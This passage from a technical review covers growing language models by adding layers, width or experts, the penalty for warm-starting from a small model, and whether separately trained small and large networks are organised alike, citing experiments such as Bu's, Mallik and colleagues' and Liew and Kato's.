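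How well a new layer learns depends on which of its weights are set to zero. Some methods zero the weights of the layer's normalisation step instead, which also makes the output zero. But the matrices that follow then receive only zeros, so at first only the normalisation weights can receive a gradient. Bu found that these layers learned poorly. Another solution, from Wang and colleagues, is to duplicate neurons inside the new layer and give the two copies opposite outgoing weights. The copies' contributions cancel, but they receive opposite gradients and so begin to differ immediately.

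Copying layers avoids the problem of copied neurons. A layer and its copy sit at different depths and receive different inputs, so their gradients differ from the first step, whereas two neurons in the same layer receive the same input. *UpLoop* (2026) copies even Adam's running averages along with the layers, then trains every layer independently.

A developer who copies several layers also has to choose their order. A three-layer network can become 1-2-3-1-2-3 (stacking) or 1-1-2-2-3-3 (interleaving). Bu found almost no difference between the two, and both worked better than repeating only the last layer. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) argues for interleaving in models that have already trained for a long time. In such models, the size of the weights increases through the middle layers and decreases slightly near the end. Stacking breaks this pattern by placing early layers directly after late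 ones. Earlier studies that favoured stacking mostly grew models early in training, when the layers were still similar.

*UpLoop* uses both approaches at different times. To reach 32 layers, it would first stack two copies of an 8-layer model to get 16 layers. It would then keep the first four and last four layers and repeat the middle eight three times, which gives 4 + 24 + 4 = 32. This second step leaves the layers closest to the input and output in place, which could help because swapping layers near the input was especially harmful in the experiments described earlier.

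### From no layers to sixty

Most methods make a model two to four times deeper. Bu increased depth by much more, starting with models that had one transformer layer or none. A zero-layer model consists only of the table that turns tokens into vectors and the output layer that turns vectors into predictions. It has no attention, so it can predict the next token only from the current token and its position.

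Such a model has no attention heads or feedforward layers. The large model therefore inherits good token vectors and output weights, but all its internal organisation, including the division of labour among heads and layers, has to form after growth.

Bu's largest experiment grew a small model into a GPT-2-type model with 60 layers and 7 billion weights. The small model had either zero layers and 0.15 billion weights or one layer and 0.27 billion. Bu trained it for 480,000 steps, added the missing layers and trained the full model for the remaining 120,000. The growth factor, the number of weights after growth divided by the number before, was about 47 for the zero-layer model and 26 for the one-layer model. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) examines how large this factor can usefully be.

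The loss jumped when the new layers were added, then fell quickly. By the end of training, it was within 0.2% of the loss of a 60-layer model trained for all 600,000 steps. For a 12-layer model with 124 million weights, the difference was under 0.5%. By the same calculation as before, growing the 7-billion-weight model from zero layers needs (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 7)/7, or about 22%, of the usual computation.

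A difference of 0.2% is small but not negligible. In the OLMoE experiments, doubling the width of the experts lowered the loss by only 2.4%, and the gap between SPARKLING and training from scratch was also about 0.2%.

The first 480,000 steps of training helped the grown model, even though the loss jumped right after growth and showed no sign of the benefit. To check whether 120,000 steps alone were enough to train the large model, Bu trained it from scratch for that long with the same learning-rate schedule. Its final loss was clearly higher than the grown model's.

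The learning-rate schedule affects how late a model can grow and still catch up. Under the widely used cosine schedule, the learning rate declines throughout training, so training can change late-added layers only in small steps. Bu used a schedule that keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. With this schedule, a one-layer model that grew to 12 layers needed about 16 billion tokens to catch up with a model that had 12 layers from the start, whether it grew after 10% or 60% of training. It could still catch up if it grew about 80% of the way through training, whereas under the cosine schedule it had to grow before about the halfway point.

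The catching-up time depended on the number of tokens, not steps. When Bu made the batches four times larger after growth, the model needed far fewer steps to reach a similar loss. Developers can therefore measure the catching-up time in a short run that grows the model early, then grow the model in the real run early enough for it to catch up before the learning rate declines.

In 150 runs with different sizes and times of growth, six-layer models were no better as starting points than one-layer models, and they took more compute to train. Growing in several stages didn't help either. If a small model's internal organisation gave the large one a valuable head start, the six-layer models should have been better starting points.

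The training runs were short for models of this size. With the batch size Bu reports for the largest model, 600,000 steps is about 39 billion tokens, or fewer than six per weight. Pythia-1b, with a seventh as many weights, was trained on 300 billion tokens. The comparison could turn out differently after much longer training, because the large model trained from scratch would have more time to benefit from its size.

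### Teleported layers

Bu explains these results by treating the small model as a large one whose missing layers are held at zero. At first, training changes only the small model's weights. When the model grows, the weights of the missing layers jump from zero to their new starting values, a jump that Bu calls teleportation. Ordinary training then continues on all the weights.

Unlike the symmetry teleportation described earlier, Bu's version can raise the loss, as it does with random or copied layers. In both, an outside procedure makes a move that gradient descent could not make.

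To estimate the cost of growing late, Bu compares upper limits on the final loss with and without growth. Their difference is

S·(L_small − L_large) + (D_new² − D_start²)/(2H)

Here S is the share of learning that happens before growth, measured by adding up each step's learning rate, and H is the sum of the learning rates over the whole run. L_small and L_large are the lowest losses the two models can reach. D_new is how far the new layers' weights are from their best values at the moment of growth, and D_start is how far they would have been at the start of training from scratch.

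The first term is the disadvantage of having trained a model that was too small. The second accounts for any advantage in where the new layers start. It is zero if they start at random, as they would have anyway, and negative if copying puts them closer to their best values. The formula also suggests why a constant learning rate helps, since it leaves more of the learning until after growth than a declining rate does.

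The formula doesn't predict the size of the effect. When random new layers are added 80% of the way through training, it allows a gap of about 80% of the difference between the best losses of the small and large models, but in the experiments almost none of that difference remained. The derivation also assumes that the loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl, which is not true of neural networks.

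A further assumption is that the best weights of the small model are also part of the best weights of the large one. If this were true, growth would never lock in a bad arrangement, because the inherited weights would not have to change. This is plausible for the token vectors of a zero-layer model, but much less certain for a trained model with many layers, because the best large model might divide the computation quite differently.

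### Why adding is easier than exchanging

Growth can leave a network's existing parts and their connections in place, whereas swapping two working parts disrupts both of them and everything that uses their outputs. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes successful growth as preserving learned interfaces, the ways trained parts have come to work together.

Growth also avoids the points where gradient descent would get stuck, because the developer changes the network all at once and can choose new weights where the gradient isn't zero. Even if the change raises the loss, training starts on the far side of any barrier and only has to reduce the loss from there.

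After the jump, the network's remaining errors drive the new parts to learn, as they do for small unused units in step-by-step learning.

The extra neurons in a wider layer could also serve as spares while old parts swap places, but growth alone does not push the old parts to swap. A new part could still take over an old part's function, as one attention head did from another in Pythia-1b, if that reduced the remaining error.

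### Growth in released models

Several developers have released models that they built by growing smaller ones. An early example is SOLAR, which, as Shravan recounts, was grown from 7 billion to 10.7 billion weights in 2023 by duplicating and restacking layers. According to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), the developers of Mi:dm 2.0 Base, a Korean-English model, started with an 8-billion-weight model and duplicated the layers that least changed the vectors passing through them. Applying such a layer twice changes the result relatively little.

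Others increased both width and depth. The *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes growing a model from 2.6 billion weights to 12.7 billion. The developers first widened it with HyperCloning, which copies the weights so that the wider model reproduces the original's activations exactly, and then added layers. HyperCloning can include a small amount of noise to break the symmetry, as *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) explains. To build the 102-billion-weight Llama-3-Motif, the developers started with Meta's Llama 3 70B. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) reports that they added layers and then neurons, using a mask that initially cancelled the new neurons' effects.

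Mixture-of-experts models can also grow by gaining experts. One common method, called upcycling, turns a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its feedforward layers. The copies have the same problem as split neurons. *Marco-MoE* (2026) notes that experts with identical starting weights have difficulty specialising, and replaces part of each expert's weights with new random ones.

By contrast, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that similar experts became different after a few training steps without further help. Its developers had expanded the set of experts in the earlier Intern-S1 to make a model with about a trillion weights. A router can separate identical experts by sending them different tokens, which gives them different gradients. The choice of which experts to copy mattered more. The developers divided the experts into groups and made sure that each group included those the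 router had ranked first or second. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly improved performance within 2,000 steps, while spreading the experts ranked first to eighth across the groups lowered it by more than 20 points.

Shravan's model, LightningLM, grew in several stages from a dense model with 1.78 billion weights to a mixture of experts with about 119 billion, gaining layers and experts. All training ran on single machines with eight graphics processors. The report gives losses but no benchmark scores, so it shows that growth on this scale is feasible but not how good the resulting model is.

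The largest well-documented case of stacking is LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Meituan. The developers trained a 14-layer model, stacked two copies of it to get 28 layers, and continued training with the same learning-rate schedule (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025). In their experiments, the loss first rose after stacking, then fell faster than in models that started from random weights, and ended lower. They show this for a smaller model that uses 6 billion weights per token, so the advantage at full size is an extrapolation.

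The 14-layer model trained on tens of billions of tokens, less than 0.5% of the 20 trillion that the full model went on to use, so saving computation cannot have been the main benefit. Growth mainly gave the large model a better starting point than random weights. The developers also had a reason not to delay growth, because their experiments suggested that training the small model for too long can make the large one learn less from each token.

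## When training a large model from scratch beats growing a small one

A grown model usually starts with a much lower loss than a new model of the same size, but its final loss isn't always lower. The LongCat-Flash developers saw signs that a small model can train for too long before it grows. Other researchers have measured when growing a model stops being better than training from scratch, and a related problem appears in networks that don't grow.

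### The warm-start penalty

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on half of the CIFAR-10 images until it converged, then continued training it on all of them. They trained a second network on all the images from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network was less accurate on new images. It reached 51.7% with plain gradient descent and 74.4% with Adam, compared with 56.2% and 78.0% for the network trained from scratch. Logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons and a convex loss, lost little or no accuracy from warm-starting.

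A few epochs on half of the data were enough to cause some of this damage. Certain learning rates and batch sizes removed it, but then the warm-started network took about as long to train as a new one. Its final weights also had little in common with its starting weights, so the second round of training had apparently erased most of the effect of the first.

Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb:

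new starting weight = λ × old weight + a little noise

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a factor λ multiplies the outputs by λᴸ. Suppose a three-layer network scores one of two classes 10 points higher than the other, which corresponds to 99.995% confidence. Shrinking the weights with λ = 0.6 reduces the lead to 2.16 points and the confidence to 90%. The predicted class stays the same, but images the network has already learned produce sizeable errors again. Without shrinking, the new images produce much larger gradients than the old ones and dominate the second round of training.

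With λ = 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of one trained from scratch and trained much faster. Adding noise without shrinking, shrinking only the last layer, and penalising squared weights each left accuracy lower. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) later used the same method on a fixed dataset, with λ = 0.4.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger project, OpenAI Five, whose developers compared a heavily edited network with one trained from scratch. The system learned the team video game Dota 2 mostly by playing against itself and defeated the world champions in April 2019. During its ten months of training, both the game and the developers' code kept changing. Instead of starting again each time, the developers edited the trained network more than 20 times, which they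 called surgery.

Most of these edits added inputs or actions, or adapted the network to a new version of the game, and only one enlarged it substantially. About two months into training, the developers doubled its main memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the number of weights 3.6-fold, from 43.8 million to 156.7 million. In an ordinary layer, they could give new neurons random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. This method didn't work in the memory layer because that layer feeds its output back into itself. They instead used small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably reducing the network's skill.

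After the championship, the developers trained a network of the final size from scratch on the final version of the game. This run, called Rerun, took two months and about 20% of the computation used to train OpenAI Five. The new network won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it.

Rerun had other advantages besides starting at full size. OpenAI Five had trained for months on older versions of the game, and its developers had experimented with training settings while it learned. Rerun used a simpler schedule based on their findings. The comparison therefore shows that a heavily edited network can fall behind a fresh one, but not how much the enlargement contributed. Surgery was still useful during the project. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major edit would have taken 40 months.

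### Shrink-zero-perturb

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, by Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, isolates the effect of growth more carefully. It adapts shrink and perturb to networks that become wider:

starting weights = 0.4 × (old weights, with zeros in the new positions) + noise

Every weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 1/√width. In a network that grows to a width of 512, for instance, an old weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus noise of about 0.04, while a new weight is only noise.

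The noise is essential because neurons whose weights are all zero would stay idle. When Mallik and colleagues grew a model from 32 million to 286 million weights, the final loss was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with it. Shrinking the old weights weakens their signals relative to those of the new neurons, so the new neurons influence the output more and receive larger gradients. Shrink factors of 0.2 to 0.4 generally worked best.

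Shrink-zero-perturb doesn't preserve the small model's function, but the grown models regained the small model's loss within a few steps. They also learned faster than models grown with Net2Net or HyperCloning, which do aim to preserve the function. When a model was grown from 77 million to 287 million weights, its loss early in training was 4.18 with HyperCloning and 3.14 with shrink-zero-perturb. By the end, the losses were 1.69 and 1.67.

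### How large the growth factor can be

The main experiments used GPT-2-style models with eight layers and between 14 million and 1.2 billion weights. Each grown model trained on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per weight. Twenty is a common estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation.

To find the limit on growth, Mallik and colleagues fix the size of the large model and the computation spent on it, then proceed as follows:

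1. Grow the large model from small models of several sizes and record the loss for each growth factor.
2. Plot the losses against the growth factor on a logarithmic scale, with training from scratch at a factor of 1.
3. Fit a parabola. Its lowest point gives the best growth factor.
4. Draw a horizontal line at the loss from training from scratch. The growth factor where this line meets the far side of the parabola is the upper limit, beyond which growth does worse.

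The table shows the results for a model with 287 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight. The last column adds the compute used to train the small model, which the main analysis does not count.

| Share of the computation used | Best growth factor | Upper limit | Upper limit, counting the small model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3.5 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 52% | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 76% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
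| 100% | 2.3 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Doubling the model's size is the safe choice because a factor of two is close to the best growth factor at the end of training and well below the largest factor that still helps. With Net2Net, that upper limit fell from about 7.5 to 1 for the same model, so no amount of growth helped by the end of training.

The exact limits are less certain than the trend, partly because they depend on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the data. A parabola is symmetric, so if it passes through the point for training from scratch, the upper limit is the square of the best factor. The models in the study also allow only four growth factors for this size, about 2, 4, 9 and 20, with none between 1 and 2.

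The drop to 1.0 in the last column may partly reflect the learning-rate schedule, which lowers the rate over the last fifth of each run. When the small model's training counts toward the same total, the grown model has to stop earlier. If it kept its original schedule, it would have missed some or all of the final drop in learning rate, which usually lowers the loss considerably.

### Why the advantage shrinks

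Some of the decline is expected, because the small model's training replaces part of the large model's early training, and this saving matters less as training continues and progress slows. But this effect would only bring the two losses together. If the model trained from scratch ends up with a lower loss, something else must be holding the grown model back.

Mallik and colleagues suggest that the inherited weights keep the grown model in a worse region of the loss landscape. That region is still good enough to speed up training when the growth factor is small. With a large growth factor, the old weights are too small a part of the network to help much, but they still limit which regions training can reach.

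They support this with several measurements. In attention layers, shrinking the old weights increased the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. It also let the weights move further from their starting values. Networks grown with Net2Net had a lower effective rank. As the growth factor increased, grown networks looked more like networks trained from scratch on all these measures.

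These results explain the fading benefit better than they explain any harm. A nearly random start should lead to nearly the same loss as training from scratch, not a higher one. In small regression networks, where the researchers could tune every run thoroughly, the best losses of grown networks and networks trained from scratch converged as the growth factor rose. Some of the disadvantage of grown language models could therefore come from training settings that suit them less well.

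Mallik and colleagues also fitted separate formulas to the losses of new models and of models that had roughly doubled in size. Each has the form

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. For a model with 100 million weights, the published values imply that training from scratch overtakes growth at around 50 tokens per weight, beyond the 30 that they tested. For a model with a billion weights, the same formulas never cross at any realistic amount of data. The study therefore gives good evidence about short training, but says little about how large models compare after very long training.

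### Small models that have trained for too long

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, varied how long the small model trained before it grew. They ran more than 450 experiments with Llama-type models of 15 million to 1 billion weights, some of which tested a change of training data instead of growth. For growth, they doubled the number of weights outside the token tables, either by duplicating neurons or by stacking copies of the layers. Their scaling law is

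loss = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens before growth and D₂ the number after it. Training the small model for longer reduces the factor D₁^(−α₁), so the grown model starts with a lower loss. But it also makes the exponent of D₂ less negative, so each further token helps less. In the version of the law that covers several model sizes, α₂ is 0.119 and α₃ is 0.003 for stacking. The exponent is then about −0.050 if the small model trained on 10 billion tokens and −0.043 if it trained on 100 billion. Doubling D₂ cuts the part of the loss that depends on data by about 3.4% in the first case and 2.9% in the second.

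The data clearly favour including this interaction. For twofold stacking, leaving out α₃ raised the typical prediction error from 0.0028 to 0.0078.

The law also predicts that a grown model will eventually do worse if its small model trained for longer, but Liew and Kato did not clearly observe this. They grew a model from 0.5 to 1 billion weights after training the small model on either 9 or 74 billion tokens. After 148 billion further tokens, the model with more earlier training had a loss 0.008 lower. After 258 billion, its advantage had shrunk to 0.004 but had not reversed. In a smaller model that trained for even longer relative to its size, random variation hid any reversal.

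Training from scratch eventually overtook growth in their comparison for the 1-billion-weight model, even though they did not count the small model's training tokens against growth. They estimate by extrapolation that stacking a small model of 100 billion weights stops being worthwhile once the training before and after growth each exceeds about 13 trillion tokens. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because that small model would be a hundred times larger than any they trained.

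### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning from new data or a new task. Mallik and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lyle and colleagues that links this loss to inactive (or "dead") neurons, low effective rank and growing weights. The remedies Mallik and colleagues describe target these symptoms. Dohare and colleagues reset a small share of the least useful neurons after each training step, while Elsayed and colleagues limit the size of the weights. A method called DASH shrinks weights selectively, sparing those that seem to encode useful features.

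Liew and Kato looked for similar signs in their models. Models that had trained for longer before growth had larger gradients afterwards, which could mean they were in a steeper part of the loss landscape where further progress is harder. Neither the size of the weights nor the variability of the loss during training was consistently related to the length of earlier training. Measurements of the greatest curvature were inconclusive.

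### Why late growth in depth can still work

Mallik and colleagues found limits of about 5 on the growth factor, but the success of late depth growth seems to contradict these limits. Bu grew a 60-layer model by a factor of up to 47 and matched a full-size run to within 0.2%.

The length of training after growth accounts for much of this difference. Bu's largest model trained on roughly 8 billion tokens after it grew, or little more than one per weight. In the table above, the limit on the growth factor was over 12 after about three tokens per weight and fell as training went on, so it could be higher after only one. Bu's smaller experiment ran for longer relative to the model's size, but it grew models of 39 and 46 million weights to 124 million, and those growth factors, 3.2 and 2.7, are within the limit.

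The studies also compare different things. Bu's grown models saved computation but had a slightly higher loss. Mallik and colleagues, and Liew and Kato, compared the models' losses after equal training at full size. Growing a model can save computation even when the model trained from scratch has the lower loss in that comparison.

Short training isn't the whole explanation, though. Bu also trained Llama-3-type models of up to 2 billion weights on 50 tokens per weight, and mixture-of-experts models on 100. All of them grew after 80% of training, so the full-size models trained on about 10 and 20 tokens per weight, respectively. Growth still made training three to five times more efficient, and the advantage increased with model size.

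Adding depth may be easier than adding width, because copied neurons receive identical gradients and copied layers don't. *Beyond Sunk Costs* reports that adding layers to mixture-of-experts models generally gave better benchmark results than adding experts, because new experts take longer to specialise. Mallik and colleagues tested only width, but Liew and Kato found diminishing returns with both kinds of growth, and more so when stacking layers, so depth alone can't explain Bu's success.

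The amount of earlier training cannot explain the difference either. Bu's zero-layer model was trained on about 31 billion tokens, or roughly 200 per weight, before it grew, while Liew and Kato's standard runs used about 70 per weight. A zero-layer model has no division of labour between layers for later training to undo, whereas Liew and Kato's small models had at least nine layers. What a small model has learned may matter more than how long it has trained, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

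All three studies mainly used schedules that hold the learning rate constant and then lower it, but they differ in when growth happens. Bu added layers while the rate was still constant. Liew and Kato usually started from small models whose learning rate had already been lowered, then raised it again. When they stacked a model taken from before the decline, the fitted value of α₃ fell from 0.017 to 0.009. Diminishing returns remained, but we can't conclude that the effect halved, because the other constants changed too. The timing of growth probably explains some but not all of the difference between the studies.

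### Is the inherited organisation to blame?

If gradient descent cannot rearrange what a small model has learned, a grown model could be stuck with a division of labour that suits its old size. Ash and Adams raise a similar possibility for warm starts: the first round of training may rule out the solutions that would best explain the full data. Logistic regression shows no clear penalty from warm starting, which fits this idea because the model has no hidden neurons to reorganise. That result also fits most other explanations, because the model's loss is bowl-shaped and has no bad regions where training could get stuck.

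Shrinking the inherited weights largely removes the penalty for not training from scratch, and it may do so by letting neurons take on new roles. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking all the weights equally leaves every neuron responding to the same inputs as before. The division of labour therefore survives, which seems to count against the idea that it causes the penalty. But shrinking also makes neurons easier to change. If a neuron's incoming weight vector has length 1, a sideways step of 0.1 turns it by about 6 degrees. At length 0.4, the same step turns it by about 14 degrees.

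Large weights aren't a sufficient explanation either, since weight penalties didn't close the gap in Ash and Adams's experiments, and Liew and Kato found no clear relation between weight size and diminishing returns. Dead neurons may still be a cause, because neither growth study reports how many there were. Most importantly, none of these studies recorded which heads or neurons did which jobs before and after growth. That division of labour can stay the same even when effective rank and distance from the starting weights change a lot.

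To isolate the effect of the inherited arrangement, researchers could look for a job that is consistently done in different layers in grown models than in models trained from scratch. They could then edit a grown model by hand to move that job to the layer where it is found in models trained from scratch, keep the size of the weights and the number of active neurons the same, and continue training. If the edited model ended with a lower loss than an unedited copy, the inherited arrangement would have been limiting the grown model's performance.

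## Whether separately trained small and large models are organised alike

When a developer trains every model size from scratch, gradient descent never has to rearrange a finished network. Each model starts from random weights, before any neuron or attention head has a settled function, and develops its own organisation during training. If a billion-weight model works best with a different arrangement from a smaller one, it can reach that arrangement without first passing through the smaller model's. The obstacles to rearrangement therefore neither predict sudden changes in organisation from one size to the next nor rule them out. A smooth loss curve can't show whether such changes occur, because the loss averages over many different kinds of text.

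### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain the curve with the quanta hypothesis, which makes three assumptions:

1. What a model must learn divides into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
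2. Models learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger model gets further down the same list.
3. The share of examples that call for each quantum follows a power law.

In the simplest version, each example needs one quantum, and the share of examples that need the kth quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). If the loss is 1 on examples whose quantum the model lacks and 0 on the rest, a model with the first n quanta has an average loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. The table shows the result for α = 1 if each quantum takes up 1,000 weights.

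| Weights | Quanta learned | Average loss | Drop from the next quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0579 | 0.0050 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0296 | 0.0014 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 0.0150 | 0.0004 |

Each doubling of the model's size roughly halves the loss, so the improvements soon become too small to see. But on examples that need quantum 11, the loss falls from 1 to 0 as soon as the model has 11,000 weights. Real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, which means that doubling the model's size removes only about 5.6% of the loss that greater size could remove.

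The first test of the idea used an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. As the networks got wider, the loss on each subtask dropped suddenly at some width, while the average loss followed a power law.

The pattern was less clear in language models. On some words, the loss of the Pythia models dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Predicting most words may require several quanta, or learning may be gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also acknowledge that scaling might completely change what networks learn, rather than just add to what smaller networks learn.

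Later work supports the arithmetic more firmly than the assumption. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, followed 64 such bit tasks during training and found that the drop in average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop on a typical task. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights. This showed when a model learning to add three-digit numbers learned to carry a digit, which was not visible in the loss curves of individual examples. However, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from the structure of the data but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts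 the effect of size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps.

Even two models with the same quanta could be organised differently. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, some tasks built on the answers to simpler ones. Networks learned the simpler tasks first when both kinds were about equally common. But when the harder tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of those first, apparently without using the simpler answers.

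### What larger models add

If larger models only add to what smaller ones learn, a small model's organisation should fit inside a large one's. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified linear network. A feature's value is the frequency of its task times the feature's strength within that task, and the best network of width N keeps the N most valuable features. Suppose task A makes up 85% of the data and task B 15%, and each task has features with strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. A's features then have values of about 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and B's best has a value of 0.15. The best network of width 2 keeps A's top two features, and the best network of width 3 also keeps B's best. Bu's estimate of the penalty for growing late assumes this situation, in which later training never has to undo anything.

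Huang and colleagues then mixed invented tasks into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Small models made some progress whenever a rare task appeared, but updates for ordinary text overwrote it before the task appeared again. Grouping the same number of examples into widely spaced batches made learning worse, as this explanation predicts. In a billion-weight model, the gradients from ordinary text were almost perpendicular to the direction needed to learn the rare task, so they undid little of the model's progress on it.

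Models of different sizes also learn skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Across 45 pairs of models, the orders had an average rank correlation of 0.81. But the agreement dropped substantially when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed accuracy. The result is also about what models can do, and models with different internal circuits could learn skills in the same order.

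Some apparent jumps in ability between model sizes are partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that failed. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, so comparing one run per size could show a sudden breakthrough when the chance of success had changed only a little.

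The change within a single run can still be abrupt. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. Every run with 160 million or 410 million weights succeeded on a task that required repeating a sequence, but some runs of smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it recovered most of the improvement, so the jump reflected a real change in the heads.

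### Networks of different widths

Whether networks of different widths learn alike depends on how developers scale the learning rate and starting weights with width. The lazy and feature-learning regimes described earlier differ in this scaling. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, extends the feature-learning scaling to deep networks, so that features change by a similar amount at every width.

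*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared networks of different widths trained this way. Beyond a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss throughout training, made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples, and had similar attention patterns and distributions of neuron activity. A width of 128 was enough for an easy image task, about 512 for the harder ImageNet, and about 4,000 for a transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

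In the theory behind μP, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one population, and a wider layer is a larger sample. If 3% of the neurons in a narrow layer respond to plural nouns, about 3% should do so in a wide one, but the neuron at a given position need not do the same job in both. The experiments kept the number of attention heads fixed and made each head wider, so they provide little evidence about how models divide work among more heads.

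On harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of several narrow networks, which removes random differences between them, but the average still did worse than one wide network. Narrow networks must therefore share some limitation, and the rare tasks that Huang and colleagues studied are a plausible example.

Later work extends the agreement in loss. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained larger models for longer, in the proportion that makes best use of computation. They then plotted

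(loss so far − lowest achievable loss) / (final loss − lowest achievable loss)

against the fraction of training completed. For transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights, the curves for all sizes fell on top of one another. Late in training, they differed by less than the loss curves of models of one size trained from different random seeds. In simpler networks, using the same learning rate at every width instead of μP broke the agreement, even where the final losses were almost identical. A mismatch in how two sizes learn can therefore go unnoticed in their final losses. The choice of optimiser matters too: *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that μP alone doesn't keep some newer optimisers consistent at realistic widths.

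### Networks of different depths

Width adds capacity within a layer, while depth adds processing steps. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) uses this distinction to separate their effects on loss. Extra steps can make a new algorithm possible. In the addition experiments, one-layer transformers never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide they were. The repetition task needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that uses the result to copy. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, so the copying head must be in a later layer.

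Large language models seem to use much of their extra depth to spread similar computations over more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted linear maps from every layer of one Qwen model to every layer of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of a 20-layer model would correspond to about layer 20 of a 40-layer model. A linear match shows that two layers hold similar information, but it doesn't show that similar heads or neurons produced it.

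If each job sits at the same relative depth in small and large models, interleaving copied layers should match the layout of a deep model trained from scratch more closely than stacking them does. Yet Bu found almost no difference between the two methods, so either the mismatch does little harm or training corrects it.

Csordás and colleagues also found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refined the prediction of the next token, and that the model didn't use more layers for harder questions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors more than they add steps of reasoning.

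Comparisons across depth are also harder to make fairly. Under μP, a learning rate that works well for a narrow network also works well for a wide one, but *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether learning rates carry over between depths. *Don't be lazy* (2025) compared several scaling rules for transformers with 2 to 128 layers. Only one let the learning rate carry over, and it was also the only one that kept every layer learning features. With the other rules, a deep model might look different from a shallow one partly because some of its layers had barely learned.

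Separately trained small and large models are organised partly alike. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports closely aligned internal features in language models that differ fourfold in size, and Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits across Pythia sizes. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found that many layers in image networks represent images similarly whatever the network's width and depth. But networks that were large for their training data also had a block of layers that were nearly identical to each other but different in each network, and wide and deep networks of similar accuracy made different mistakes.

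### Path dependence between runs of one size

Models of the same size can differ too. Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on the course training took. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have debated how strong it is. They separate several questions that may have different answers:

- How much do runs with different random seeds differ, in behaviour and internally?
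- Do the differences form distinct clusters, and does a run stay in the cluster it enters early on?
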